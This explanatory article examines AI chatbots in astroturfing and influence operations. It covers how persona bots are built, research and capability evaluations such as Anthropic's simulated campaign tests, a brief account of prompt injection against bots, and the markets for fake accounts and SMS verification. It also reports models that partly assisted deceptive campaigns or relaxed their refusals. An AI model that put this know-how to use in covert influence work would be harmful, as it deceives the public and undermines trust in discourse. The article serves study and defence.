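# Cheap conversational bots in astroturfing and influence campaigns

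## What these bots are and what came before them

A conversational bot is software that reads messages and answers them in ordinary language. Banks and airlines use these bots for customer service on their websites. The same software can also run social media accounts that pose as private citizens and praise a government or a product for a hidden sponsor. Since about 2023, researchers, platforms and AI companies have been exposing networks of these accounts and debating how effective they are.

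After Russia launched a Zircon hypersonic missile near NATO's borders in 2025, users of the Russian social network VKontakte argued about the launch under a post. An account named Dmitry accused one critic of ignoring Ukrainian attacks on the self-proclaimed republics of Donetsk and Luhansk. Hours later, an account named Nadezhda, whose profile described a "housewife and loving wife", insisted that the launch was only a military exercise. A real user's bot-detecting browser extension tagged both names "bot/promoted", and the two accounts went silent. The Moscow Times' *Online, Russia Invents Ukrainians Who Cheer On Its Occupation* (2025) places them among thousands of fake accounts that push pro-Kremlin views on the network.

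Most of the subject's vocabulary applies to this scene. Dmitry and Nadezhda are social bots, meaning social media accounts run wholly or partly by software. The housewife is a persona, the invented identity, views and manner of writing that an operator gives to one fake account. Personas can be quite detailed. The same investigation describes one named Roman Koshelev, aged 29, with a gym selfie taken from a sports-nutrition channel and the motto "Sport is life". The campaign behind the accounts is an influence operation, an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Its method is astroturfing (after a brand of artificial grass), which means making a sponsored message look like spontaneous support from many independent people. The bots' comments also count as inauthentic engagement, which covers likes, follows, views, shares and comments from fake or paid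 accounts.

The Moscow Times calls the accounts bots but does not report whether the replies came from a person typing, a stock of prepared lines or a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes replies to whatever text it is given. An onlooker could hardly tell from two short comments.

Language models wrote all 1,532 comments analysed in Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), *How Far Did They Go?*. The comments were posted by 33 accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose members post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the accounts from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling the forum. The personas included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment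 on Reddit Users*. In 43% of the comments, the model wrote in the first person as someone with such an identity. The accounts were part of an experiment and did not promote a sponsor's message. They also did little arguing back, since the comments were spread over 1,515 threads and the accounts nearly always posted only once in each.

### Open bots, disguised bots and amplifiers

News reports use "bot" for at least three things. Some bots are openly presented as bots. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a standard definition of a chatbot, "a computer program designed to simulate conversation with human users". They told participants that they would be talking to a chatbot, and 336 people then discussed US defence spending with one. Two of the chatbot's three versions framed the same facts to favour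 lower or higher spending. An open bot can still push a view, but the person talking to it knows it isn't a fellow citizen.

A disguised bot keeps readers from knowing who is addressing them. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes at least 686 accounts on X that took on conservative personas and used a language model to reply to real users' posts about US federal elections. The arguments in such replies may be no worse than those in a party leaflet, but they appear to come from an unpaid stranger, whose opinion readers have reason to weigh differently from an advertisement.

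Other bots hold no conversation. They only like, repost or view posts to raise the counts shown under them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial platform, built with Anthropic's own model Claude, that managed about a thousand fake X accounts aimed mainly at Malaysian politics. The operator's control panel had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the sitting prime minister's account. Anthropic could not verify the operator's figures for views delivered. Language models helped build the platform and write for its fake news site, but raising view counts requires no language ability.

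Some bots write full sentences but do not converse. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online manipulation, worked with analysts at OpenMinds to study 3,634 automated accounts on the messaging app Telegram for its report *Digital occupation* (2025). Between January 2024 and April 2025, these accounts left about 316,000 comments in channels that serve the occupied parts of Ukraine. The comments often showed signs of a language model at work, but the accounts did not engage with other commenters. DFRLab distinguishes them from bots that debate real users and suggests a reason for the difference, which is that isolated comments create an appearance of general agreement without provoking anybody to contradict them. *Characterizing and Detecting Propaganda-Spreading Accounts on Telegram* (2024), by contrast, found coordinated accounts that replied to users in Russian-language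 channels and groups and sent up to 5% of the messages in some channels.

Some conversations also have no outsiders in them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a network that used ChatGPT to write both a post on X and the comments replying to it. A passer-by would see a discussion among several people. This is a very pure form of astroturfing, because it can create that appearance without persuading anyone. A reported number of "AI bots" in a campaign may therefore count accounts that debate people, accounts that post comments but never answer replies, or accounts that only press a button.

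### From scripts to language models

Software that imitates conversation is about sixty years old. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a description of ELIZA in 1966. ELIZA searched each typed sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a template. "I am very unhappy these days" would match a rule for "I am" and produce the reply "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" If ELIZA found no keyword, it used a stock remark such as "Please go on".

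Building a rule-based bot took a programmer, or at least someone patient enough to write rules by hand. Hobbyists later wrote tens of thousands of rules for a single program. The bots were recognizable because they parroted users, repeated stock phrases and had no knowledge of the subject. Weizenbaum chose ELIZA's best-known role, a psychotherapist, with these limits in mind, since a therapist can plausibly answer a question with another question. A bot posing as someone defending a missile launch could not do that for long.

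On social platforms, the scripted approach mostly took a cruder form, with many accounts posting the same text. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes these older networks as dependent on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. That made them easy to find, because detectors looked for similarities unlikely to arise by chance, such as a hundred accounts posting the same sentence in the same hour.

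The chatbot-building tools of the 2010s were made for customer service. Their bots sorted messages by "intent", the term for what a user wants. A shop employee would create an intent called "opening hours", type in a dozen ways of asking about them, and write the answer. The tool trained a small classifier on the examples. When a customer wrote "are you there on Sunday?", the classifier scored the message against every intent, and if the best score was high enough, the bot sent the prepared reply, perhaps after identifying the day in the message. Otherwise, it sent an apology and asked the customer to rephrase.

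These tools let people who could not program build bots, but only for narrow subjects, because every topic needed its own intent, examples and answer. Users could tell they were talking to a bot as soon as they strayed from the listed topics, and it answered the same question in the same words each time. This hardly matters for a shop, because customers don't mind that they are talking to a bot. An astroturfing campaign would have had to predict whatever an angry stranger might say about a war and write a reply to each remark in advance, so hiring people to argue was more practical.

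A bot that uses a language model doesn't need the list. The model receives text that can include a description of the persona, the thread so far and the stranger's latest comment. It continues that text one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each according to probabilities it learned in training. The reply is new each time and refers to what the stranger actually wrote. To change the persona, the operator rewrites a paragraph of plain description. Whoever builds the bot needs to know how to write instructions and connect the model to an account, and ready-made tools now do much of the connecting. Some operators automate more than the replies. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, describes groups in China, Iran and Israel whose AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant prompting) ran thousands of fake accounts and, in some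 campaigns, also opened them.

Bots built on language models have also been recognizable as bots, though for other reasons. In mid-2023 a team at Indiana University found more than a thousand bots promoting cryptocurrency scams on Twitter. The computer scientist Filippo Menczer recalls that the coders had been "a bit sloppy" and had let through posts in which ChatGPT refused a request (Menczer, in *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs*). Graphika's *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025) describes more than 500 pro-Russian Telegram accounts, some of which accidentally published the instructions used to produce their replies. When a channel about migration shared a video of a Peruvian police officer in a Grinch costume raiding a drug den, the network posted 28 indignant messages within minutes, many accusing the US government of misplaced priorities. Users complained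 about bots, and administrators deleted posts and banned accounts.

The older programs failed when they ran out of prepared text, but these networks failed because nobody read the text before it went out, which an operator can correct. The exposed cases also overrepresent careless operators, because investigators found these networks partly through their blunders.

### The Internet Research Agency in 2016

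Before language models, influence operations needed staff to argue with strangers online. In 2013 the newspaper Novaya Gazeta exposed an office in St. Petersburg where paid "trolls" praised Vladimir Putin and the mayor of Moscow online. Each reportedly had to publish about 100 comments a day. The Internet Research Agency, owned by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, brought the same kind of work to the 2016 US presidential election. Swed and Giemza write in *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns* that this operation employed hundreds of workers to run bots and fake accounts on several platforms, so it was already partly automated, but people still handled the conversations.

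The automated Telegram accounts in DFRLab's study averaged 84 comments a day each, with a median of 50. One account therefore came close to the daily quota reported for one employee, and the network had thousands of accounts, though they were never all active at once. This comparison somewhat overstates the software's output, since only about a third of its comments were unique.

The fullest evidence on what the agency's human labour achieved comes from Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during 2016, collected the posts in their feeds, and checked whether those shown more of the agency's posts changed their views more. They estimated that 32 million Americans on Twitter could have seen at least one post from the agency in the eight months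 before the election, but 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of all exposures, and 10% for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed held about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who needed little persuading to vote for Donald Trump, had about nine times as many of the Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

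Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the campaign and changes in voting, perceived polarisation or attitudes on eight policy issues. For 17 of 18 attitude and polarisation measures, they could rule out a relationship larger than a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual spread of people's answers). Their model predicted that the exposure changed Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points compared with no exposure, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. The study only indirectly supports the claim, common in summaries, that the campaign had no effect on turnout, because it counted staying at home as one part of a wider measure of deserting Hillary Clinton.

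The estimates depend heavily on a small and very partisan group, since one per cent of this sample is about fifteen people. Eady and colleagues warn that the relationship might have been different if the posts had reached other users. Their data are observational and cover only Twitter.

Researchers also disagree about what the agency wanted. Schroeder and colleagues accept the finding but decline to call the operation a failure, because its aims also included sowing uncertainty and distrust. The survey addresses part of this question. US government reports named polarisation as a goal, and heavier exposure was not associated with a growing sense that the candidates were far apart. The survey did not measure faith in elections. Eady and colleagues acknowledge that such a campaign may work indirectly, through the alarm its discovery causes. That could well be true of 2016, but the effect would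 depend little on how well any single troll argued.

Schroeder and colleagues see the agency as limited by its human staff, who cost money, work at a certain pace and can test only so many variations, and they expect language models to lift those limits. The Twitter data suggest a different limit. The agency's posts appeared in a great many feeds, but mostly those of people who already agreed with it, and cheaper text would not obviously change that. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, also accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as unsettled.

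Three questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether campaigns have become cheaper when all their expenses are counted, not only the wages of people who write comments. The second is whether bots have made campaigns more persuasive, either to a reader who argues with one bot or to a reader who meets many. The third is whether campaigns have grown in the number of fake accounts and comments or in the number of real people who read them.

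## How a conversational bot is built and what it must be able to do

A language model only takes in and produces text, so a conversational bot needs ordinary software around the model to open a social network, log in to an account and look up what it wrote yesterday. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) lists five parts of an automated system: the model, a description of the persona, a memory, a set of rules for choosing actions, and a connection to the platforms.

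Suppose a construction firm wants a planned bypass to look popular in a small town. One of its fake accounts is Carol, a retired nurse who is tired of the traffic outside her house. A real resident comments under a local newspaper's post that the road would send lorries past the primary school.

### One message, from reading to recording

The program first collects the thread, either by requesting the text through the platform's programming interface or by operating a web browser much as a person would, and produces a plain transcript of who wrote what. Mistakes here affect every later step. If the program fetches only the newest comment, the model has to guess which school the resident means. Carol may reply earnestly to a joke if the program fetches the words but not the pictures. The program has to cut or summarise a very long thread, and may drop the point everybody is arguing about.

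The transcript also contains text written by strangers, which a model can't reliably distinguish from its operator's instructions. A resident who suspects Carol can post a comment telling her to forget her instructions and write a poem about tractors. Developers call this a prompt injection. They mostly test for more serious versions, such as a hidden sentence in an email that makes an AI assistant forward private messages. In benchmark results that Anthropic published in September 2026, an attacker with fifteen attempts had a 1% chance of success against its own Fable 5.1 model and 24% to 53% against most models from other developers. How vulnerable Carol is to such a comment probably also depends a lot on which model writes for her.

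Next, the program uses the transcript, the account's recent activity and the operator's rules to decide whether Carol should reply now, reply later, press "like" or stay quiet. The rules can be as simple as answering any comment that mentions the bypass. They can also adapt, so that the program learns from likes and answers which threads are worth replying to. Simple rules don't detect when a reply would look odd, so Carol might argue for the bypass beneath a notice about a fatal accident. The indignant Telegram replies to the Grinch video had this problem, since few real people would have reacted like that.

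To have Carol reply, the program sends the model her description, the transcript and notes on her earlier comments. The model returns a draft, in which Carol might agree that the school matters and add that lorries already pass it every morning.

When drafting a comment, the model may refuse and return an apology instead. It may slip out of character, so that a persona described as a retired nurse writes like a press office. Drafts can also be too similar, because the prompt includes the same persona description every time. A comment that concedes a point and then brings up traffic is unremarkable on its own, but becomes part of a pattern when thirty on the same profile do this.

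Memory causes more trouble the longer an account lasts. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the program has to supply Carol's past each time. If she mentioned two grandsons at the school in March and the program leaves that comment out in June, the model may write that she never had children, and anyone who scrolls through her profile can see the contradiction. Sending her entire history with every request becomes slow and expensive as it grows. Builders therefore store the history and have the program look up only the parts that seem relevant, but it sometimes picks the wrong ones.

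Some operators check each draft before posting it. A person, a simple filter or a second request to a language model checks the draft against the persona, then passes, rewrites or rejects it. Operators who skip this step risk publishing the model's refusals and the instructions it was given, as the cryptocurrency bots on Twitter and the Telegram network did. A model is a cheap checker, but it may miss the same faults that the writing model produces, such as stilted sentences.

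The program then submits the text through Carol's account. The platform returns a link to the published comment, or an error if it has logged the account out, asked for a new verification code or suspended it. Replacement accounts are supplied by a separate trade. Finally, the program records the comment along with any likes, answers or removal, and consults this record the next time. If a comment is missing from the record, the program can contradict it later. A program that counts likes as success may also learn to please other bots, or people who already wanted the bypass, instead of persuading anyone else.

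### What the tools take over

Few operators have to build all of this themselves. They can avoid the hardest part by renting a model, which the developer trains and runs on its own machines. The operator's program sends text to the model and receives text back, and the operator pays by the amount of text.

A chatbot builder packages the model with the software around it. Anthropic's *ChatPlace gives solo creators an AI marketing team with Claude* describes a lawful example. ChatPlace sells to coaches, beauty bloggers and other people who run a business through Instagram, mostly from a phone. Its agent answers direct messages and comments in the owner's documented voice. It reads text, voice messages and pictures, compares what a customer wants with the owner's products and prices, revives conversations that have gone quiet, books meetings and takes payments. The main difference from Carol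 is that the account belongs to the person whose voice the bot uses. The bot otherwise needs most of the same abilities.

When ChatPlace tried its first models, followers immediately recognised the replies as robotic, and the company concluded that generic chatbot text was worse than no chatbot. Some models lost the context partway through a task or got worse over long conversations. Few customers knew how to write good instructions for a model, so the product writes most of them. To control costs, ChatPlace uses a small model to sort incoming messages, a larger one to run the main product, and the most expensive one for complicated reasoning.

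In a blind comparison, nine out of ten early testers preferred Claude's replies. This figure comes from a marketing case study by Anthropic, which supplies the model and doesn't give the number of testers. The case study is therefore better evidence of what such a product does than of how well it works.

An orchestrator is software that links a model, a schedule and social accounts, which come from different suppliers. Its user sets up a chain of steps on a screen. For example, at nine o'clock the orchestrator takes the next row of a spreadsheet, sends it to a model and publishes the answer on the chosen accounts. Ordinary companies use orchestrators to publish announcements or copy enquiries into a customer database.

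NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom) in Riga tried this arrangement in 2025. Its researchers regularly buy fake engagement for harmless posts to see whether platforms remove it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, in which they also automated posting across platforms for one AI persona. A spreadsheet held the prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o turned them into posts, and a commercial orchestration tool published these on every platform tested, with no human step after setup.

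In this publishing test, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues used non-political content to measure the platforms' defences. They didn't measure readers' opinions, so the test provides no evidence about persuasion. A chain that runs from a spreadsheet to a publishing tool doesn't have to read a thread, decide whether to answer or remember an earlier remark. It could post Carol's opinion of the bypass on seven networks every morning, but it couldn't reply to the resident worried about the school.

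The operator still needs skill, mostly judgement. They have to know what people in the town complain about, invent a persona those people would believe, describe it well, choose the threads and notice when the replies begin to sound wrong. They also have to repair the connections when a platform changes its pages or locks an account. Programming helps with the repairs, but a person who has managed a shop's social media accounts already has many of the other skills.

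### Hosted and open-weight models

The operator also has to choose between a hosted model, which runs on the developer's machines, and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer of a hosted model can train it to refuse some requests, scan requests as they arrive, investigate customers afterwards and close their accounts. The developer can also decide who gets which version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of one model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

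A model may help with part of a request and refuse the rest. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on sixteen influence-operation scenarios, each run as ten conversations with a simulated user who gradually revealed a deceptive purpose. Some requests looked like ordinary office work, such as editing copy or sorting posts. In one campaign, Mythos 5.1 helped with the legitimate messaging but declined to write the coordinated posting schedule and the invented account histories meant to make the accounts look independent. It also sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, or relaxed a refusal later in the conversation. In a separate election test, a user kept asking for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept declining, but its explanation described how to construct one.

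These results are for the model without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds in its products, but they still show why refusals may not stop a campaign. A request for one comment by a retired nurse about a bypass gives a model little reason to refuse, and the deception lies mainly in how the operator uses the answer.

Olejnik argues that covert operators should prefer a downloaded model because no supplier is watching it. Requests to a hosted service can expose an operation's aims and targets, and the service can cut the operator off. Hosted models also change or disappear. OpenAI withdrew several models of the GPT-3 generation in January 2024 and a preview of GPT-4.5 in July 2025. Anyone who had adjusted a persona to one of these models would have had to start again with another.

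OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless both caught influence operators among their own customers. Perhaps these operators accept the risk because the companies' models write better and are more convenient than downloaded ones. Many other operators may also be using downloaded models undetected. The companies' reports don't show which explanation is right, because each company sees only the traffic on its own service.

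### Four small models and eight personas

Olejnik tested whether a downloaded model writes well enough, using four models small enough to run on a powerful home computer. Gemma 3 has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Mistral Small 3.2 has 24 billion, and Qwen3 has 30 billion, of which it uses about 3 billion at a time. The fourth was Gemini Nano, which comes with Google's Chrome browser and whose size Google doesn't disclose.

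Each of the eight personas was a short list of traits that gave an age, a gender, an ideology, a style, a tone and a directive such as "agree" or "disagree", but no life story. One was far right, aggressive and sarcastic, and another was moderate, empathetic and motivational. Olejnik deliberately included some awkward mixtures, such as a right-wing persona who was both empathetic and sarcastic.

The conversations came from 180 old threads on r/ChangeMyView, the forum where the Zurich researchers ran their live experiment. The person who opened each thread had marked the comment that best answered or changed their view. In "response mode", the model saw the opening post and replied to it. In "engagement mode", it also saw the marked comment and had to reply to that. Four models, each using eight personas, replied to every thread in both modes, producing 11,520 replies.

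No person scored them. Olejnik gave that job to Qwen3, one of the four models in the test. It marked each reply from 1 to 5 for how well the style, the tone and the political stance matched the persona, and the persona-fidelity score is the average of the three marks:

persona fidelity = (style + tone + stance) / 3

A reply with marks of 5, 4 and 4 scores 4.33. Qwen3 judged every reply twice, once against the persona description alone and once against both the description and the thread.

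All four models did well by this measure, with average fidelity between 3.9 and 4.4 in both modes, whether or not the judge could see the thread. Fidelity depended little on the model and more on the persona. In engagement mode, the moderate, empathetic persona gained 0.47 points when the judge could see the thread, and the empathetic, sarcastic right-winger lost 0.46. That loss matters for a real campaign because forum readers always see the thread, and a comment that sounds in character on its own can sound wrong as a reply.

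The judge found no refusals among the 11,520 replies, which puts the true refusal rate for such requests below about 0.03%. The models were much less reliable at following length instructions. Olejnik asked for about 300 characters, but only 3% to 25% of replies, depending on the model, came within 20% of that target in response mode, and 20% to 59% did in engagement mode.

Replying to a counter-argument hardened the content. Olejnik measured this with a separate ideology score. It combines how closely the reply matches the persona's ideology (1 to 5), how intensely it expresses it (1 to 5) and whether it contains typical cues (0 or 1), such as nationalist themes for a far-right persona:

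ideology score = 0.6 × adherence + 0.3 × intensity + 0.1 × cues

The models' averages were 3.39 to 3.75 in response mode and 3.88 to 4.05 in engagement mode. For the four far-left and far-right personas, Olejnik also counted the replies that were both very intense and full of the expected cues. These "extreme" replies made up 42–64% of the total in response mode, depending on the model, and 69–85% in engagement mode. The aggressive, sarcastic far-right persona reached at least 94% with every model in engagement mode, while the empathetic, analytical one, defined as equally far right, stayed between 37% and 67%.

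This hardening appeared in replies that were each written from scratch and never answered, so the experiment can't show whether a persona becomes more radical as an argument goes on. More likely, an opposing argument gives the model something definite to contradict. The four models' average ideology scores rose by 0.30 to 0.53, but some of that rise may come from intensity alone, because one extra point for intensity adds 0.3 to a reply's score even if its ideas stay the same.

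Olejnik concludes that fully automated production of influence content is within reach of small organisations and individuals. The evidence for the writing is good, but the experiment left out other parts that the claim depends on. No human scored the texts, so a fidelity of 4.2 means that Qwen3 rated a reply as in character, and Reddit users might disagree. Repeating the judgements with the randomness turned off changed the scores by at most 0.06 points, which shows that the scoring is consistent but not that it is accurate.

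Qwen3's replies got the lowest average fidelity of the four models in both modes, so there is no sign that Qwen3 favoured its own writing as judge. Even an outside model might be a poor judge, though, because language models may all give high scores to phrasing that people find artificial. A panel of forum users reading a few hundred of the replies would have tested this.

Olejnik also posted nothing, for ethical reasons, so no stranger could argue with a persona, ignore it or report it. Each persona wrote one comment per thread and carried no memory into the next, so the experiment could not have revealed an inconsistency like Carol's vanishing grandsons. The study tested two of the five parts on Olejnik's list, the model and the persona description, and added an automatic checker. It described the memory, the rules for choosing actions and the connection to platforms but did not build them.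 Olejnik thinks the remaining work is to integrate the parts, and expects fully autonomous systems in the medium term, after a stage in which people still choose the targets and tactics.

StratCom's orchestrator filled one of these gaps by publishing without supervision. Neither project had a bot hold a conversation with a stranger, let alone keep one up for weeks.

### From writing for a campaign to running one

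Whoever runs a campaign has to open and maintain accounts, divide up the roles, respond when a platform bans half the accounts, and change approach when a message doesn't work. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a test of whether its models could do this work on their own. It publishes the results in system cards, the safety and capability reports released with its new models.

The test puts a model into a simulation of several social networks, with tools for working on them and moderation that hinders it. The model is assigned either an astroturfing campaign to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate, or a campaign to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each culture. For the main scores, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had less of the training that teaches it to avoid harm, because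 a model that refused the assignment would not reveal its skill.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version met an average of 59.5% of 70 success criteria in the turnout scenario and 42.1% in the division scenario. The older Opus 4.6 reached 54.4% and 33.7%. With full safety training, the models scored close to zero because they generally refused from the start. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction for most operational steps. It also could not manage personas and networks effectively or coordinate what the accounts published. Outside evaluators reached similar results.

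Anthropic made the test harder for the Claude Opus 5 card in July. The model now had to find phone numbers and email addresses before it could open accounts. It could read replies to its posts, and the simulated operator could change the goal halfway through. The new scores are out of 32 and are medians of eight attempts at the largest campaign size, so they aren't comparable with April's percentages. The helpful-only Opus 5 scored 23.5 on the turnout campaign and 26 on the division campaign, and Mythos 5 scored 24 and 23.5. Anthropic still expected Opus 5 to need substantial human direction in a real campaign, but for "many" steps rather than "most", the word it used in April.

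By September, the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 in the two scenarios, at least five points above Mythos 5 in each. This put it in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, the higher of its two danger levels for manipulation. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive operation from beginning to end, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

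Anthropic nevertheless classified the Tier 2 result as inconclusive for two reasons. The model scored at or near the simulation's maximum, so the test no longer separates models close to the threshold. Claude itself also simulated the people the model was supposed to influence, and real people may not come to trust an account or change their minds the way a simulated audience does.

The simulated audience is a strong reason for caution about any claim that these models can manipulate voters. The ceiling is less reassuring, because a model well past the threshold would also score near the maximum. Anthropic now says that Mythos 5.1 has operational capability in running influence campaigns, and its account of the September test doesn't repeat the earlier judgement about substantial human direction. That judgement may therefore be out of date for the organisational work, at least inside a simulation.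 In November the company replaced Mythos 5.1 with the more capable Mythos 5.2, so the September scores no longer describe its best model.

The version of Mythos 5.1 with full safety training refused both assignments, as earlier models had. Such refusals protect against a customer who states the plan openly, but not against an operator who uses an open-weight model. Olejnik points out that an operator can replace one model with another that has weaker safety training. The helpful-only scores are most useful for estimating what such an operator could do if a downloadable model became equally capable.

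### Which abilities are cheap and reliable now

The table rates each ability for a small operator in late 2026 and leaves the price of accounts aside.

| Ability | Cheap now? | Reliable now? | Evidence and main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent text | Yes | Yes, for short comments | Small models wrote all of Olejnik's replies without a refusal, but often missed the requested length |
| Steady persona | Yes | Probably, within one reply | Fidelity averaged 3.9 to 4.4 out of 5, according to a model and not to human readers; nobody followed the personas over time |
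| Memory | Partly, as costs rise with the length of the history | Not yet | ChatPlace found that some models lost context, and was still working on how to search millions of conversations quickly and well, according to Anthropic |
| Timing | Yes, for scheduled posts | Yes for schedules, unproven for choosing when to reply | The automated posting by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues needed no judgement about a conversation |
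| Managing many accounts | Unclear | In simulation only | Mythos 5.1 scored close to the maximum without its full safety training, against simulated platforms and users, in tests by Anthropic |

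## Fake accounts and bought engagement

Carol, the invented nurse who supports the bypass, needs an account that can get past the platform's checks, and real people have to see what it posts. A model that writes well solves neither problem. If the platform suspends Carol within an hour, hardly anyone reads her remark about the lorries. Even if the account stays up, it starts with no followers, so a post on her own page may reach nobody.

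Operators can buy what they need from several kinds of supplier. Some rent out phone numbers for opening accounts. Account sellers open profiles in bulk or resell ones that already have a history. Engagement sellers control thousands of accounts and charge for their likes, views, follows and comments. The larger firms do several of these jobs and have customer support, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues checked what else the bots they bought had promoted and found mostly cryptocurrency scams and commercial advertising, which suggests that political campaigns aren't the main customers.

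### Phone numbers and SIM farms

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone and open the account only after the user types it in. This check, called SMS verification, works because most people have only one or two phone numbers. A verification seller defeats it by receiving the code on one of its own numbers and passing it to the customer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade as a cornerstone of online manipulation.

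The phone numbers used to open fake accounts often come from SIM farms, banks of devices that each hold dozens or hundreds of SIM cards. In October 2025, police shut down a large one in Latvia and seized 1,200 devices and 40,000 cards. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) puts the number of fake accounts opened through it at close to 50 million, with phone numbers from more than 80 countries. That is about 1,250 accounts for every card seized. One card can serve hundreds of platforms, but to reach that total the owners probably also replaced cards over time or reused numbers. The accounts Eurojust describes were used for fraud, not politics. In one scheme, criminals wrote to parents on WhatsApp, posing as a son or daughter who had a new number and urgently needed money.

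Some suppliers are much smaller. Singh (2026), in *Ahmedabad Cyber Police bust ‘Boss Scam’ ring, exposing 4,500 SIM cards*, reports that police accuse an Indian sales agent for mobile operators of using customers' biometric data to activate extra numbers without their knowledge. The police say the agent sold some 21,000 codes for shopping and gaming services at about 100 rupees each, and about 900 WhatsApp codes at about 250 rupees each, over about five years.

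The price of a verification code can overstate what an account costs someone who owns the SIM card, because one card can verify several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (2026) illustrates this with older published data on Google accounts, in which 58% of the abusive accounts belonged to groups of at least five that shared a phone number. If a 42-cent card verifies five accounts, each verification costs about 8 cents.

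### The Cambridge price index

Dek and colleagues built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) to track these prices daily for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. They identified 17 sellers and ranked them by web traffic. A script collects each seller's price and stock (the number of verifications on offer) for every combination of country and platform. The global index uses four sellers at a time, with others in reserve. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, a seller should publish its prices and stock, preferably without a login. The index therefore describes the open part of the market, and state operators may have private supplies it does not capture.

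The average gives more weight to sellers with more stock:

average price = sum of (price × stock) / total stock

If one seller offers 900 codes at 10 cents each and another offers 100 at $1 each, the average price is 19 cents, but a customer who needs the more expensive kind still pays $1.

From July 2024 to July 2025, a verification cost on average $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. By September 2025, sellers had suspended verifications with Russian numbers after a new law banned registering accounts for third parties, but sellers based in Russia still offer numbers from elsewhere.

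Prices also depend on the platform. The average was $1.02 for WhatsApp, $0.89 for Telegram, $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.08 for Facebook. Country averages don't show these differences. Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) reported that a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp but $0.08 for X. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told Reuters that stricter vetting might explain the higher prices for messaging apps.

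The researchers also tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts. They succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number, since many platforms now block the cheap virtual numbers that companies buy in bulk. The index records the price of a verification without adjusting for how often the resulting account works. If buyers pay for failed attempts too, the less reliable seller would have to charge less than a quarter of the other's price to be equally good value.

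Platforms can suspend an account even after it passes verification. Facebook is among the cheapest platforms to verify for, at 8 cents a code, but when Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues created accounts automatically, Facebook and Bluesky suspended them at once. Automatic registration worked on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube. The cost of a Facebook campaign therefore includes replacing suspended accounts as well as buying codes.

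### Prices before elections

Prices for fake accounts might rise before a vote if influence operations buy many of them. Dek and colleagues examined prices for eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections, held between the summers of 2024 and 2025. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts. They found no link between prices and elections for the other six platforms, including Facebook and Instagram.

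They attribute the difference to what other users can see. A WhatsApp or Telegram account is tied to a visible phone number, so a persona who claims to live in a country needs a number from that country. Most Facebook users can't tell where someone registered an account, so an operator can buy Facebook accounts wherever they are cheap, without necessarily raising the price in the country holding the election.

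This explanation is sensible and fits the pattern across platforms, but the index records only sellers' asking prices and how many verifications they list, not who buys them. Prices would also rise if mobile operators checked SIM sales more strictly before a vote, or if sellers expected political customers and charged more in advance. Scammers who exploit elections also need local numbers. Data on completed sales would help, because extra demand should increase sales as well as prices, while a shortage should reduce sales. Someone would still have to trace the accounts to learn what they were for. The result for Facebook and Instagram is equally limited, because political buyers could be active there without changing any one country's price.

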